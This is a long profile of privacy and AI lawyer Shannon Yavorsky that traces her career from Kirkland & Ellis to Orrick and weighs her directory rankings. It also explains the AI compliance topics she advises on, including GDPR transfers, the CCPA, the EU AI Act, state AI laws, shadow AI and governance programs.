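# Shannon Yavorsky: career in privacy, technology and AI law

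## Education, bar admissions and career before Orrick

Shannon Yavorsky is a privacy and technology lawyer and a partner at Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe, an international law firm founded in San Francisco. Orrick's page on her, *Shannon Yavorsky*, lists her as co-leader of its Cyber, Privacy & Data Innovation group, which handles data protection and cybersecurity, and of its artificial intelligence (AI) practice. It lists her in both San Francisco and London. She joined Orrick in 2020 as a specialist in European privacy law, after years working on intellectual property and company takeovers.

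### Degrees and licences

Venable (2017), a firm based in Washington, DC, listed four qualifications when it hired Yavorsky as a partner. She earned a B.A. at the American University of Paris in 1997 (Venable gave no subject) and an MPhil in philosophy, with honors, at Trinity College in 1999. She then earned a postgraduate diploma in commercial intellectual property from Nottingham Law School in England in 2008, and a master's in the same subject, with distinction, from the same school in 2010. Commercial intellectual property covers who owns patents, copyrights and trade marks, how owners license them, and what happens to them when a company changes hands.

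The list omits how she qualified as a lawyer. A master's in intellectual property does not by itself entitle anyone to practice, and Venable mentioned no general law degree, professional course or period of training. England has long let graduates in other subjects qualify by taking a conversion course and then training at a firm, so a philosophy degree would not have prevented her from qualifying there. Neither Venable nor Orrick said in their accounts of her whether she took that route or in which country she first qualified.

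In March 2020, *American Lawyer* reporter Samantha Stokes wrote that Yavorsky was licensed in California, England and Wales, and Ireland. U.S. lawyers are licensed by state, and England and Wales form a single jurisdiction separate from Ireland. Biographies from Yavorsky's years at Orrick agree with Stokes. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, describes her in its profile *Shannon Yavorsky* as qualified in U.S., Irish and English law. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, published a fuller biography in *Privacy Law Essentials for Digital Advertising Professionals*, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals published a similar one in *Shannon Yavorsky*. Both call her "uniquely qualified in California, England and Wales and Ireland."

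Orrick's current page has nearly the same sentence, but without Ireland. The change seems fairly recent, since the IAPP page that names all three countries also lists a talk she gave in April 2023. Orrick doesn't explain the omission, which is not evidence that her Irish licence has ended.

These sources are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because conference organizers usually print whatever biography a speaker or her firm sends them, and the matching wording here points to a common text. None of the biographies gives an admission date or current status, which are best checked in official registers. For England and Wales, anyone can use the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Solicitors Register* to check whether a person is a solicitor and where they work, though the regulator can withhold details in exceptional cases. The register doesn't cover barristers, the other branch of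 the English profession, who have a separate regulator. Yavorsky calls herself an "attorney", an American term that doesn't show which branch she belongs to. The State Bar of California and the Law Society of Ireland keep their own registers.

### From London to San Francisco

Of the firms on her record, Squire Patton Boggs has the least detail. Stokes listed it among her former employers, as did the IAPP in a notice of her 2020 move, but neither gave dates, an office or a job title. The firm's name dates only from 2014, when Squire Sanders merged with Patton Boggs; a press release that Lawdragon (2012) carried in November 2012 still used the name Squire Sanders. Yavorsky was by then a partner at Kirkland & Ellis. If she worked at Squire before Kirkland, as the order of the firms in both notices suggests, the firm had an earlier name when she was there.

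Kirkland & Ellis (2012) announced in October of that year that it had made 84 lawyers partner, including Yavorsky, who practiced intellectual property law in London. Nineteen of the 84 practiced intellectual property law, and she was the only one of the nineteen outside the United States. The other four new partners in London worked in corporate law, debt finance or private funds, which suggests that the office focused on deals and that an intellectual property lawyer there would spend much of her time examining what a company owned before someone bought it.

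One such deal came in December 2013, when Kirkland advised the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Canadian pension fund, on buying the British biscuit maker Burton's. Jameson Legal's *Kirkland & Ellis Represents Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan on Acquisition of Burton's Biscuits* (2013) lists Yavorsky as the intellectual property partner, with three associates, on a team that also had corporate, finance, tax and antitrust lawyers. Two of the other partners, Justin Hutchinson and Sam Norris, had been promoted in the same round as Yavorsky. Burton's had annual sales of more than £340 million, under names such as Maryland Cookies, Jammie Dodgers and Cadbury Fingers. In a purchase like this, intellectual property lawyers typically check whether the company owns each brand or only uses it under licence, and whether a licence survives a change of owner.

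She moved to California within the next three years or so. On March 7, 2017, Venable announced her as a partner in San Francisco, arriving from Kirkland. Kirkland also had a San Francisco office, and Venable did not say whether she had already transferred there or was moving from London.

Venable put Yavorsky in both its privacy and data security practice and its intellectual property practice. The privacy work its announcement described was mostly about Europe: contracts for sending personal data abroad, website terms, agreements with vendors who handle data, and applications to the Privacy Shield, a transatlantic scheme. The rest of the announcement covered deals and disputes. She advised private equity firms, investment banks and Fortune 500 companies on the technology and intellectual property in mergers, investments and reorganizations, with clients in fields from software to fashion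 and travel. She also worked on intellectual property securitizations, in which a company raises money from investors against the future income from its patents, brands or royalties.

The two practices overlap. A lawyer who checks a target company's trade marks before a sale already reads its contracts to see what it has the right to use. A customer database raises similar questions, such as whether the company collected the data lawfully and may transfer it to a buyer. James Nelson, who ran Venable's San Francisco office, called the overlap "more vital now than ever" for clients in the Bay Area and expected Yavorsky to connect the two practices. His office had tripled in size in a little over three years, and he wanted to extend the firm's privacy practice to it.

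The IAPP and IAB versions of her Orrick biography describe her as evaluating "privacy and security risks in corporate transactions" and no longer list intellectual property as a separate practice. She seems to have kept working on deals but handled different questions in them, though a biography shows only what a lawyer and her firm choose to advertise.

### Why European privacy law mattered in California

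Stuart Ingis, Venable's chairman, linked the 2017 hire to "new privacy regulations taking effect in Europe next year" and said Yavorsky was licensed to practice law in Europe. The main regulation was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on May 25, 2018.

The GDPR protects personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. A name counts, and a location history or a phone's advertising identifier can too. The law binds any organization established in the EU. It became a problem for Californian companies because it also binds organizations with no European office if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. For example, it covers a San Francisco company that sells a fitness app to users in France.

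That company then needs a legal ground for each use of the data, such as the user's consent or the need to perform a contract with the user. It must tell people what it does with their data, give them a copy on request and, in many cases, delete the data if they ask. If an outside vendor stores or processes the data, the company and the vendor need a written contract with terms that the law prescribes. These contracts are usually called data processing agreements, and Venable said Yavorsky worked on them. When a breach puts people at risk, the company must notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. For the most serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

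Moving data out of Europe brings a further set of rules, and these take up much of Yavorsky's early privacy record. Suppose a company's Paris office sends customer records to headquarters in San Francisco. The GDPR allows this freely if the European Commission, the EU's executive, has decided that the destination protects personal data adequately. The Commission had made no such decision for the United States as a whole, so companies mostly relied on one of two workarounds:

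- **Standard contractual clauses.** The Commission publishes a contract, and the sender and the recipient both sign it. The recipient thereby takes on European-style duties toward the data, whatever its local law requires.
- **The EU-U.S. Privacy Shield.** An American company certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed a set of privacy principles. The promise was voluntary, but once a company had made it in public, American regulators could enforce it.

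In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, the predecessor to the Privacy Shield, because of concerns about American surveillance. In July 2020, four months after Yavorsky joined Orrick, the court struck down the Privacy Shield too. It upheld the standard clauses but required companies using them to check whether the destination country's law undermined the contract. After each ruling, companies needed their lawyers to redo data transfer arrangements that had been valid until then.

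California's own privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), took effect on January 1, 2020, two months before Orrick hired Yavorsky. It gave Californians the right to learn what personal information a business holds about them, have it deleted, and stop the business from selling it. It originally covered for-profit businesses operating in the state that had more than $25 million in annual revenue, handled data on at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices, or made at least half their revenue from selling personal information.

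The CCPA borrows from the GDPR, but the GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground before it uses personal data, while the CCPA generally let a company use the data if it gave notice and let people opt out of a sale. A "sale" included exchanges for other valuable consideration, not only for cash, so companies had to work out whether their advertising arrangements counted. A business that had prepared for the GDPR already had much of what it needed, such as a record of the data it held and a procedure for answering requests, but it still had to build the opt-out.

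The IAPP lists two talks by Yavorsky from her time at Venable. The first, in Baltimore in December 2018, compared people's rights over their data under the GDPR, the CCPA and Canada's privacy law. The second, at the IAPP's 2019 Global Privacy Summit, was called "Leveraging GDPR to Comply With CCPA."

None of this strictly required a European licence, and many American lawyers advised on the GDPR without one. But the regulation leaves some matters to each country's own law, including parts of the rules on employees and children, and a local qualification matters more for those. Ireland is particularly important to Californian clients because several of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, which makes the Irish regulator their lead supervisor under the GDPR. Since the United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020, Ireland has also been the only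 EU member state among the jurisdictions in Yavorsky's biographies, so its absence from Orrick's current page matters to a client who wants an EU-qualified lawyer.

### The move to Orrick

Stokes reported the move in *The Recorder*, a California legal newspaper, on March 2, 2020. Orrick had already been expanding in the field, and a year earlier it had hired a group of cybersecurity and data lawyers from the law firm Ropes & Gray to open a Boston office. One of them, Heather Sussman, co-led Orrick's cyber and privacy advisory practice by then and spoke for the firm about hiring Yavorsky.

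Sussman said Yavorsky could help with CCPA issues in California and with the laws she expected other states to pass, while offering "invaluable insights into GDPR's far-reaching impact on the companies we represent." Sussman also called her a "fantastic complement" to Keily Blair and James Lloyd in Europe. Asia IP's *Orrick Herrington & Sutcliffe launch cyber and privacy litigation initiative* (2020) reported that the two joined Orrick's London office as partners that month to lead a new team for privacy and cybersecurity litigation and regulatory enforcement in the UK and EU. They would handle disputes and investigations from London, while Yavorsky advised companies on compliance from San Francisco.

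Yavorsky likewise told Stokes that being "an English and Irish attorney in California" had put her in a strong position to advise on the GDPR and on "the growing complexity of privacy law in the U.S." She noted that more states were considering laws similar to the GDPR, and argued that companies needed scalable privacy programs they could adjust for each new law. She would not name her clients, and said she was still talking with them about whether they would follow her to Orrick.

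## Leadership, client work and rankings at Orrick

Yavorsky became head of Orrick's privacy group within about two years of joining the firm in March 2020. On April 4, 2022, Orrick (2022) announced that it had hired Kelly Hagedorn, an enforcement lawyer in London, and quoted Yavorsky as "head of our cyber, privacy & data innovation practice." Orrick didn't say when she had taken over.

### Running the privacy group

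Yavorsky seems to have succeeded Heather Sussman, who co-led the cyber and privacy advisory practice in 2020 and also practices as Heather Egan. The legal market researcher BTI Consulting has described Sussman as head of the global group. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Heather Egan Sussman*, places her one level higher, as head of Strategic Advisory & Government Enforcement (SAGE), a business unit that includes the privacy group and others such as antitrust and white-collar defense. Sussman most likely moved up from the first role to the second, but neither profile has a date or names a successor.

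Yavorsky was still the only named head in 2024. Orrick introduced her as "head" of the global group in a podcast episode about the American Privacy Rights Act, a bill proposed that spring to set a national privacy standard (JD Supra, *Latest Posts › Cybersecurity*). By June 3, 2026, the firm was describing the group as "co-led by Shannon Yavorsky and Joe Santiesteban" in a job advertisement, *SAGE* (2026).

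The shared leadership therefore began sometime in the two years between. Orrick announced new U.S. leaders in April 2025 (Lawdragon, 2025). The firm named Aravind Swaminathan lead partner for regulatory and enforcement work and Amanda Lawrence deputy leader of SAGE, but announced no change at the top of the privacy group.

Santiesteban is a partner in Seattle who manages data breaches. According to the Orrick biography published with his article *5 Things SaaS Companies Should Consider Doing to Prepare for Data Breaches* (2024), he directs the investigation after an attack, works out whom the company must notify, and advises on the regulatory inquiries and class actions that often follow. Yavorsky concentrates on compliance work before anything goes wrong, though she also advises on breaches, and Santiesteban runs simulated incidents to help clients prepare. A third partner, Christian Schröder,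 leads the group in Europe, according to Competition Policy International's *Christian Schröder*.

### How Orrick divides the AI work

Yavorsky's AI role is harder to date than her privacy role, partly because Orrick and the directories have used several names for it. Legal 500, a directory of law firms, wrote that she "leads the firm's AI working group." That edition probably dates from 2024, because it also mentions a partner's departure in December 2023. In the April 2025 announcement, Orrick named Laura Barr "a co-lead" of its "Artificial Intelligence initiative." In its current biography of Yavorsky, Orrick says she co-leads the "Artificial Intelligence (AI) practice."

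These may be three names for one team, or the working group may have grown into the practice. Orrick didn't name Barr's fellow leaders in the announcement. Yavorsky is the most likely candidate, given her earlier role, but the announcement doesn't show when she became a co-leader or whether she had previously led the whole effort alone.

The division of work is clearer. Orrick's *Global Counsel to AI Companies*, a page for prospective clients, gives four contacts:

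- Yavorsky for advisory and regulatory work
- Barr for corporate work and transactions
- Annette Hurst for litigation and intellectual property
- Nick Farnsworth for the AI Law Center and its tracker of AI laws

Orrick answers some common questions on the same page, which helps show what each area covers. It refers a company that receives a letter objecting to its training data to the copyright litigators, and an investor preparing a company for sale to the mergers team. Three questions go to the privacy group that Yavorsky co-leads: which state laws govern generative AI, what to check when licensing data to train a model, and what to tell website visitors about a chatbot. A question about screening résumés with AI goes to the employment lawyers. A single AI product could need advice from several groups, and Yavorsky's part is mainly to work out which rules apply and how the company can follow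 them.

Orrick says in its *AI Law Center* that its AI team has 350 lawyers, who advised more than 500 clients in the previous 12 months. Those lawyers also handle venture financing, lawsuits and electricity contracts for data centers, so 350 is the number who do some AI work, not the number who report to Yavorsky. The figure may also be out of date, because Orrick gave the same two numbers in an earlier version of the site, the *AI Resource Center*, but has since changed the deal figures beside them. Orrick says it has given product and policy advice, which is closer to Yavorsky's own field, to more than 115 companies.

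### The AI Law Center

The AI Law Center is a public website about AI regulation, with a tracker that summarizes AI laws in force in U.S. states, a guide to the EU AI Act, and links to official information about AI laws elsewhere. The EU AI Act sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is and whether a company provides the system or uses it. The United States has no general federal AI law, so a company selling one product nationwide may have to follow different rules from state to state, and it can use the tracker to start finding them.

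Orrick also publishes regular updates. Its *AI Law Center January 2026 Updates* (2026) covered a New York law on developers of the most advanced models and how state attorneys general responded to a possible federal override of state AI laws. It sorted new state laws by subject, such as employment and real estate, and tracked pending bills, including a California proposal to ban chatbot toys.

The tracker's earlier version left out biometric laws and comprehensive privacy laws, which Orrick warned might also affect AI. For example, a shop that uses AI to recognize customers' faces could find no AI-specific law in its state and still break a biometric law. A company would therefore need to check the tracker against its privacy obligations.

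Farnsworth deserves at least part of the credit for creating the center. When he became a partner in January 2025, Orrick (2025) said that he had "co-created" it and that he co-led the firm's AI practice development. Orrick didn't name the other creators. In its job advertisement, Orrick credits the privacy team as a whole with the center, the EU guide and the state tracker. Yavorsky led or co-led that team, so she may well have helped create the center, but Orrick doesn't name her as a creator in either account.

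### Client work

Orrick describes Yavorsky's clients by industry without naming them. This is normal for advisory lawyers, whose work is confidential and rarely ends up in court.

The client work Orrick describes most fully is for a medical device company that makes products for managing diabetes. Yavorsky advised the company on launching a monitor that it sells directly to consumers, developed an AI compliance program, negotiated the privacy terms of a joint venture, and worked on compliance with the EU AI Act. Selling directly to consumers can affect which privacy law applies. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, binds healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors who handle data for them. If a clinic supplies a glucose monitor and keeps the readings in a patient's file, HIPAA protects those records. If someone buys the monitor from its maker, the maker may hold the same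 readings outside HIPAA, in which case it has to consider state privacy and consumer protection laws.

For the AI program, the company has to find out where its products use AI, decide which risk category of the EU law each use falls into, and assign someone to keep the records. Her work on the joint venture draws on her older deal practice, since two companies that share a product have to settle who may use the customer data, for what purposes, and who must act if someone steals it.

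She also wrote AI governance and responsible use policies for a network of independent primary care practices and advised it on preparing for security incidents. For a multinational technology company, she advised on AI legislation in the EU and the United States, helped it deal with regulators, and trained its staff in both regions. She advised a computing infrastructure company on the privacy questions that arise when it develops algorithms.

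Some of her work has little to do with AI. She built a worldwide privacy program for an American non-profit advocacy group to comply with the GDPR. For a network security company, she prepared employee privacy notices and data transfer agreements, and advised on vendors' cookies and chatbots. This is similar to the work Venable described when it hired her in 2017.

An earlier edition of Legal 500 lists Microsoft, Wells Fargo and Carnival among the privacy group's clients, and a later edition adds Meta, NVIDIA and Unilever. Legal 500 doesn't match clients to lawyers, so it doesn't show whether Yavorsky represented any of these companies. The cases it highlights are mostly lawsuits over data breaches or website tracking, which other partners are better known for handling.

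### The Gen AI Policy Builder and Privacy in a Box

Orrick has turned some of this advice into products. The Gen AI Policy Builder helps a company write rules for how employees and contractors use AI tools, including tools that don't generate text or images. Such a policy typically lists the tools staff may use, the information they must not enter, and the work a person has to check. Orrick says it tailors the policy to the client, balancing "creativity, efficiency and risk management." It also offers a version on Orrick Tech Studio, its website for startups, and recommends that version to founders who are trying out AI tools and don't know how to begin a policy.

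Privacy in a Box is broader and involves more help from lawyers. Clients get legal advice and a platform for managing their data and compliance, and use both to update policies, check vendors and respond to incidents. The idea resembles the scalable privacy programs that Yavorsky described to Stokes in 2020.

In Yavorsky's biography, Orrick says she designed Privacy in a Box, but in the job advertisement it credits both tools to the team. Both accounts could be true if she led the design and others built it. Orrick calls the platform "unique" but gives no user numbers or results in these descriptions. A prospective client would want to know how much of the work the software does, how much a lawyer does, and who updates the product when the law changes.

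### Rankings and awards

Orrick calls Yavorsky "a leading authority" on American and European privacy, cybersecurity and AI issues. She has some outside recognition, but less than that description suggests.

Most of that recognition comes from legal directories, which collect opinions about lawyers. Firms usually send the directories' researchers a description of their recent work and the names of clients willing to discuss it. Chambers' *Ranking tables* says the directory includes firms recommended by in-house lawyers, other outside experts and lawyers in private practice. A good ranking is therefore evidence of reputation among clients and competitors. It is much weaker evidence that the advice was right, which is especially hard to judge in compliance work, where success often means that nothing happened. Firms also choose which lawyers to put forward, so a lawyer's absence can reflect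 that choice as well as the market's opinion.

Chambers places Orrick in Band 2, its second-highest tier, for AI in the United States. Hurst is the only Orrick lawyer it ranks there, in Band 1 for intellectual property. Chambers also puts the firm in Band 2 of its top national table for privacy and data security and ranks four partners in narrower fields: Michelle Visser and Swaminathan for litigation and cybersecurity, Sundeep Kapur for advertising technology, and Thora Johnson for healthcare. Yavorsky is not among them. Her work would fit best in Chambers' separate table for privacy alone, but its U.S. page for Orrick shows no lawyer from the firm in that table.

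These are the directory's national pages for the United States. Chambers also publishes guides to other countries, and Yavorsky works from London as well, so her absence from these pages doesn't prove that Chambers has never ranked her. In 2022 Orrick advertised a Band 1 privacy ranking from Chambers Global. Chambers USA is a separate guide, so the current Band 2 there doesn't by itself mean that the firm's ranking has fallen.

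Legal 500 gives Yavorsky more prominence. It lists her as practice head in both editions, and in the earlier one it called her "a go-to for international data transfer issues," which is specific praise that fits her background. But "practice head" is her position at Orrick, not a Legal 500 rating. The directory's Hall of Fame, for lawyers it considers to be at the top of the profession, includes Heather Egan but not Yavorsky. Nor is Yavorsky mentioned in the published client comments, in which clients praised colleagues such as Swaminathan, Visser and Santiesteban, mostly for handling breaches and disputes.

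The later edition is already out of date on Egan. It still places her at Orrick, but she has since moved to the law firm Morgan Lewis, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Morgan Lewis Bolsters Cybersecurity and Privacy Practice With Two New Partners* reported.

Yavorsky's clearest individual listing is in the 2024 guide to 500 leading cyber lawyers worldwide by Lawdragon (2024), a legal publisher. The guide is alphabetical and unranked, and it also includes Schröder, Swaminathan and other Orrick colleagues. Inclusion in a list of 500 is a fairly broad form of recognition.

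Yavorsky does not appear in Lawdragon's smaller guides to AI and legal technology. Hurst is the only Orrick lawyer in both Lawdragon (2025) and Lawdragon (2026). Many of the lawyers listed are litigators, but the 2026 guide also includes specialists in AI compliance and governance, so her kind of work was eligible. Lawdragon draws on submissions as well as its own research and vetting with peers and clients. Gibson Dunn has twelve lawyers on the 2026 list and Orrick has one, which may partly reflect how many names each firm submitted.

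Other honors belong mainly to the firm or to her colleagues. Orrick (2025) reported that the *Financial Times* had ranked it sixth among innovative law firms in North America and named Swaminathan one of the ten most innovative practitioners. According to Orrick's *Cyber, Privacy & Data Innovation*, *American Lawyer*'s California Legal Awards named the firm Tech Industry Advisory Team of the Year in June 2025 and recognized Yavorsky and three other partners, Hurst, Kristin Seeger and Libby Moulton, for AI and technology. This is the most direct outside recognition of her AI work, although the award went to a team and Orrick's notice doesn't describe each partner's contribution.

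## Public speaking, writing and advice on AI compliance

Yavorsky's public talks have moved from privacy toward AI along with her practice. The IAPP lists talks she gave to privacy professionals between December 2018 and April 2023. In 2024 she discussed a federal privacy bill on Orrick's podcast, then joined a panel on AI policy at the firm's San Francisco office. By January 2025 she had given a webinar on AI governance with Laura Belmont, general counsel of the data company Civis Analytics, and later that year she and her Orrick colleague Julia Apostle were guests on a podcast about the EU AI Act. In October 2026 she spoke to an audience of programmers on the Software Engineering Daily podcast, in an episode titled *AI Regulation and What Every Tech Company Should Know*, hosted by the engineering executive Kevin Ball. Orrick says she also trains companies' legal departments on AI.

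In the episode, Yavorsky and Ball covered four tasks that a company can do in order: work out which laws apply, sort its uses of AI by risk, deal with unapproved tools and recorded meetings, and build an AI governance program. Explanations that don't mention Yavorsky or Orrick are general background, not her advice.

### Which laws apply

The United States has no general federal AI law, but American companies that use AI must still follow many laws. Software Engineering Daily describes "overlapping circles of regulation," in which privacy, cybersecurity, consumer protection, employment and intellectual property laws apply alongside the newer AI laws. It also calls the circles concentric, but "overlapping" is more accurate because a single product can fall under several largely unrelated laws.

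Yavorsky has written about stadiums that use facial recognition to shorten queues. JD Supra lists her November 2025 article on the subject under the EU AI Act, the GDPR, the CCPA and biometric information. Lawyers for a stadium that buys one such system may need to check all four areas.

The older laws deserve attention first because regulators already enforce them. In 2025 Yavorsky also wrote about a $1.55 million settlement with California's attorney general, the largest under the CCPA at the time, and the state privacy agency's orders against two retailers, Todd Snyder and Tractor Supply. All three were ordinary privacy cases, so a company that concentrates on new AI statutes and neglects its opt-out form could still be fined.

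AI laws are hard to count because the total depends on how an AI law is defined, and a bill can mention AI without placing any duty on a business. Software Engineering Daily gives a figure of more than 150 state laws, but Orrick's tracker already listed more than 160 in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *In-House Counsel Must Rethink AI Playbook Before Regulators Do* (2026) counted more than 240 enacted state bills that refer to AI.

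No company has to follow every AI law, because some cover only government agencies and others deal with deepfakes or healthcare. A company can narrow the list by asking where its customers and employees are, what each system does, and whether it built or bought the system. It has to ask again because the law keeps changing. The law firm Alston & Bird's midyear review, *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), found that states were still passing laws on automated decisions, companion chatbots, deepfakes and professional services that use AI.

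### Sorting uses by risk

The podcast contrasts a low-stakes manufacturing tool with a high-stakes system that makes decisions about loans or healthcare. The stakes depend more on how a company uses the software than on the software itself. It could use the same language model to summarize a machine's maintenance records and to rank job applicants, but ranking applicants would carry far more legal risk.

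The EU AI Act works in a similar way. It bans a few uses outright, such as some kinds of social scoring, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, including many systems for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. It requires some other systems, such as chatbots, to disclose that they are AI, and places few duties or none on most remaining uses.

Orrick's *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which Yavorsky wrote with Nick Farnsworth, Matthew Coleman and Peter Graham, explained that a "consequential decision" under Colorado's original AI law was one that significantly affected someone's access to, or terms for, things such as education, a job, a loan, housing, insurance or healthcare. The law covered systems that made such a decision or were "a substantial factor" in it, so a company couldn't count on avoiding the law by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended.

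Colorado has since replaced that law, but the same kinds of decision continue to attract regulation. Alston & Bird found growing obligations for businesses that use AI in employment, housing, finance and healthcare, so a company that reviews those uses first is unlikely to waste the effort.

### Shadow AI and recorded meetings

A company can only sort the AI uses it knows about. Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools their company hasn't approved. It often starts innocently, when someone with a deadline opens a free chatbot on a personal account. Companies usually look for it by checking network records and expense claims and by asking staff. Asking works better if employees don't expect to be punished for answering honestly, and if the company offers them an approved tool that does the same job.

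Yavorsky had dealt with a related problem in a blog post for The L Suite, a community for in-house lawyers, which drew on her webinar with Belmont. In *Legal Considerations for AI Adoption* (2025), which announced the post, Orrick warned companies against putting sensitive client data or confidential business information through a language model without an enterprise licence. Under a consumer account, the provider may be free to keep what a user types or train on it. A business contract usually restricts both, though the terms vary. Bloomberg Law's *What to Negotiate Before Deploying AI Coding Assistants at Work* notes that some coding tools keep data for 30 days, and recommends a contract that bars the provider from keeping any data after generating the output.

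Orrick also warned that companies could end up with product code that copyright can't protect. U.S. copyright covers only human authorship, so if a programmer accepts a block of AI-written code unchanged, the company may have no copyright in it. Bloomberg Law advises companies to make sure their contract with the AI vendor gives them any rights in the output. The contract settles which of the two owns those rights, but it can't create a copyright the law doesn't recognize, and a competitor that obtains the code might be free to use it.

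Trade secret law can fill part of the gap. It protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and according to another article on Yavorsky's JD Supra list, the company doesn't have to register anything. The two warnings are therefore connected, because if a company relies on secrecy to protect its AI-written code, an employee who pastes that code into a personal chatbot account may weaken the only protection it has.

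Yavorsky and Ball discussed how recorded meetings can become a liability in litigation. This can happen even when the company has approved the recording tool. A transcript is a document that an opponent in a lawsuit can often demand. People speak loosely in meetings, and an automatic notetaker records bad jokes and half-formed worries about a product along with the decisions. The company can set a short retention period in advance, but once it expects a lawsuit, it generally has to keep whatever is relevant.

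Making the recording can also break the law. California, for example, requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. Jennifer Ruehr's Law360 article *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* discusses allegations that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations and that Granola's notetaker joined video calls without participants knowing. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that some corporate lawyers had begun removing AI notetakers before meetings started.

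### Building a governance program

The last step turns these separate checks into a routine. The Colorado alert is the best guide to what Yavorsky thinks a program needs, because she, Farnsworth, Coleman and Graham ended it with preparations that businesses could begin before the law was final:

- Set up a framework for evaluating and managing AI risks.
- Keep records of how the company developed its own AI, how people should use it, and what the company did to reduce the risks.
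- Create a process for assessing AI that the company gets from others.
- Add AI risks to existing procedures, including those for contracts with vendors.

A fairly small company could do most of this by extending its privacy program, which may already include a list of systems and a procedure for checking vendors. It also needs to decide who can approve a new use and who can stop one, or its framework will have little effect. It could base the structure on the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a U.S. government agency. Orrick lists the NIST framework among the subjects on which Yavorsky advises.

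An AI policy for employees, such as the one clients can create with Orrick's Gen AI Policy Builder, is only one part of a compliance program. Bloomberg Government likewise urged legal departments that already have an "acceptable use" policy to reassess their approach, because companies that don't plan for change will have to rebuild their programs with each new rule.

### A factory tool and a loan system

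The contrast between manufacturing and lending comes from the podcast. The two companies below are hypothetical, as is the way they apply each step.

The first company makes metal brackets and buys a camera system that checks for cracks and rejects faulty parts. Pictures of brackets contain no personal data, so privacy law hardly matters, and the main legal document is the contract with the vendor. The system is low-risk because a mistake means rejecting a good bracket or sending a bad one to a customer. That depends on the customer, though, because a cracked bracket in an aircraft is serious.

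The answer would change if the company also used the camera to measure how fast each employee works. The company would then hold personal data about its staff, and if it used the results to decide whom to dismiss, the system would influence decisions about their jobs. The answer would also change if the camera stopped a press when it detected a hand in the way, because the EU has special rules for AI that serves as a safety component of a product.

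The bracket maker's bigger risk may come from shadow AI. If an engineer uploads a customer's confidential drawings to a personal chatbot account to find out why defects are rising, the company may have broken its agreement with the customer, even though the approved camera has caused no legal problem. The company's governance program can be short: a named person responsible for the camera, a check on its accuracy, an approved chatbot for engineers, and a new review if anyone wants to use the camera for something else.

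The second company lends money online and uses software to score applicants and refuse some. Many more laws apply to it. Orrick lists two of them among Yavorsky's subjects: the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers the use of credit reports, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers how financial companies handle customer information. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. State AI laws may add duties, as may the EU AI Act if the lender scores people in Europe.

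This is a high-risk use, even if a loan officer makes the final decision based on the score. The duty to give reasons also limits which software the lender can sensibly buy. If the vendor can't explain why the model rejected an application, the lender will struggle to explain it to the applicant.

Shadow AI is also worse in lending. A loan officer who pastes bank statements into an unapproved chatbot to get a summary exposes personal data and may also let an untested system influence the decision. If an AI notetaker records an analyst saying that the lender's model approves 60% of men but 45% of women with similar incomes and debts, a lawyer for a refused applicant would want that transcript. Banning notetakers would reduce the evidence, but the lender would still have to find out why the results differ and fix the model if it is discriminating.

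The lender therefore needs a fuller program than the bracket maker. It should test the model before using it and at intervals afterward, get documentation from the vendor, record each decision, and give someone the authority to reconsider a refusal. The original Colorado law would have required several of these things, including an impact assessment and a chance for the applicant to correct the data and seek human review.

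### Explaining new statutes

In her short, practical legal alerts, Yavorsky explains whether a law covers a company, what the law requires and how likely it is to change. Three alerts from 2025 show how useful this advice can be and how quickly it goes out of date.

She and her three co-authors began the Colorado alert, dated September 12, 2025, by warning that the law might change before it took effect. Legislators had just postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, after failing to agree on revisions in a special session. She and her co-authors then distinguished the duties of developers, who build or substantially modify a high-risk system, from those of deployers, who use one. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to document matters such as a system's purpose, training data and limitations, while deployers needed a risk management program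 and had to notify people before the system helped make an important decision about them.

The alert also used a letter from Governor Jared Polis to suggest which duties might shrink, such as the obligation to report discrimination to the attorney general. This caution was justified, because in May 2026, a month before the law was due to take effect, Colorado passed SB 189, which Kelley Drye's *State AI Legislation* (2026) calls effectively a repeal and replacement. The alert is now mainly a record of the old law, and a company should read SB 189 before relying on any duty the alert describes. The four general preparations are still more useful because they didn't depend on the statute's exact wording.

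California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, affects far fewer companies. JD Supra lists Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) among Yavorsky's publications. The law applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Running 10^15 operations a second each, 10,000 chips would take about 116 days to reach that number. Developers must count the operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original training run.

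Orrick pointed out that the law could cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, and that California's technology department must review developments every year. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, although National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that some provisions start later. The bracket maker and the lender would almost certainly fall outside it, since neither trains a frontier model. National Law Review still recommends that companies deploying such models check whether the law applies to them.

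The third alert covered a proposal to pause enforcement of most state and local AI laws for at least five years, part of a budget bill the U.S. Senate was considering in June 2025. JD Supra lists two versions among Yavorsky's work, one written while the pause was still in the bill and a revision from July 1, after the Senate had removed it. The revised version, Orrick's *What Happened to the Big Beautiful Bill's AI Regulation Enforcement Pause?* (2025), had several authors and a contribution from Domenic Boresta.

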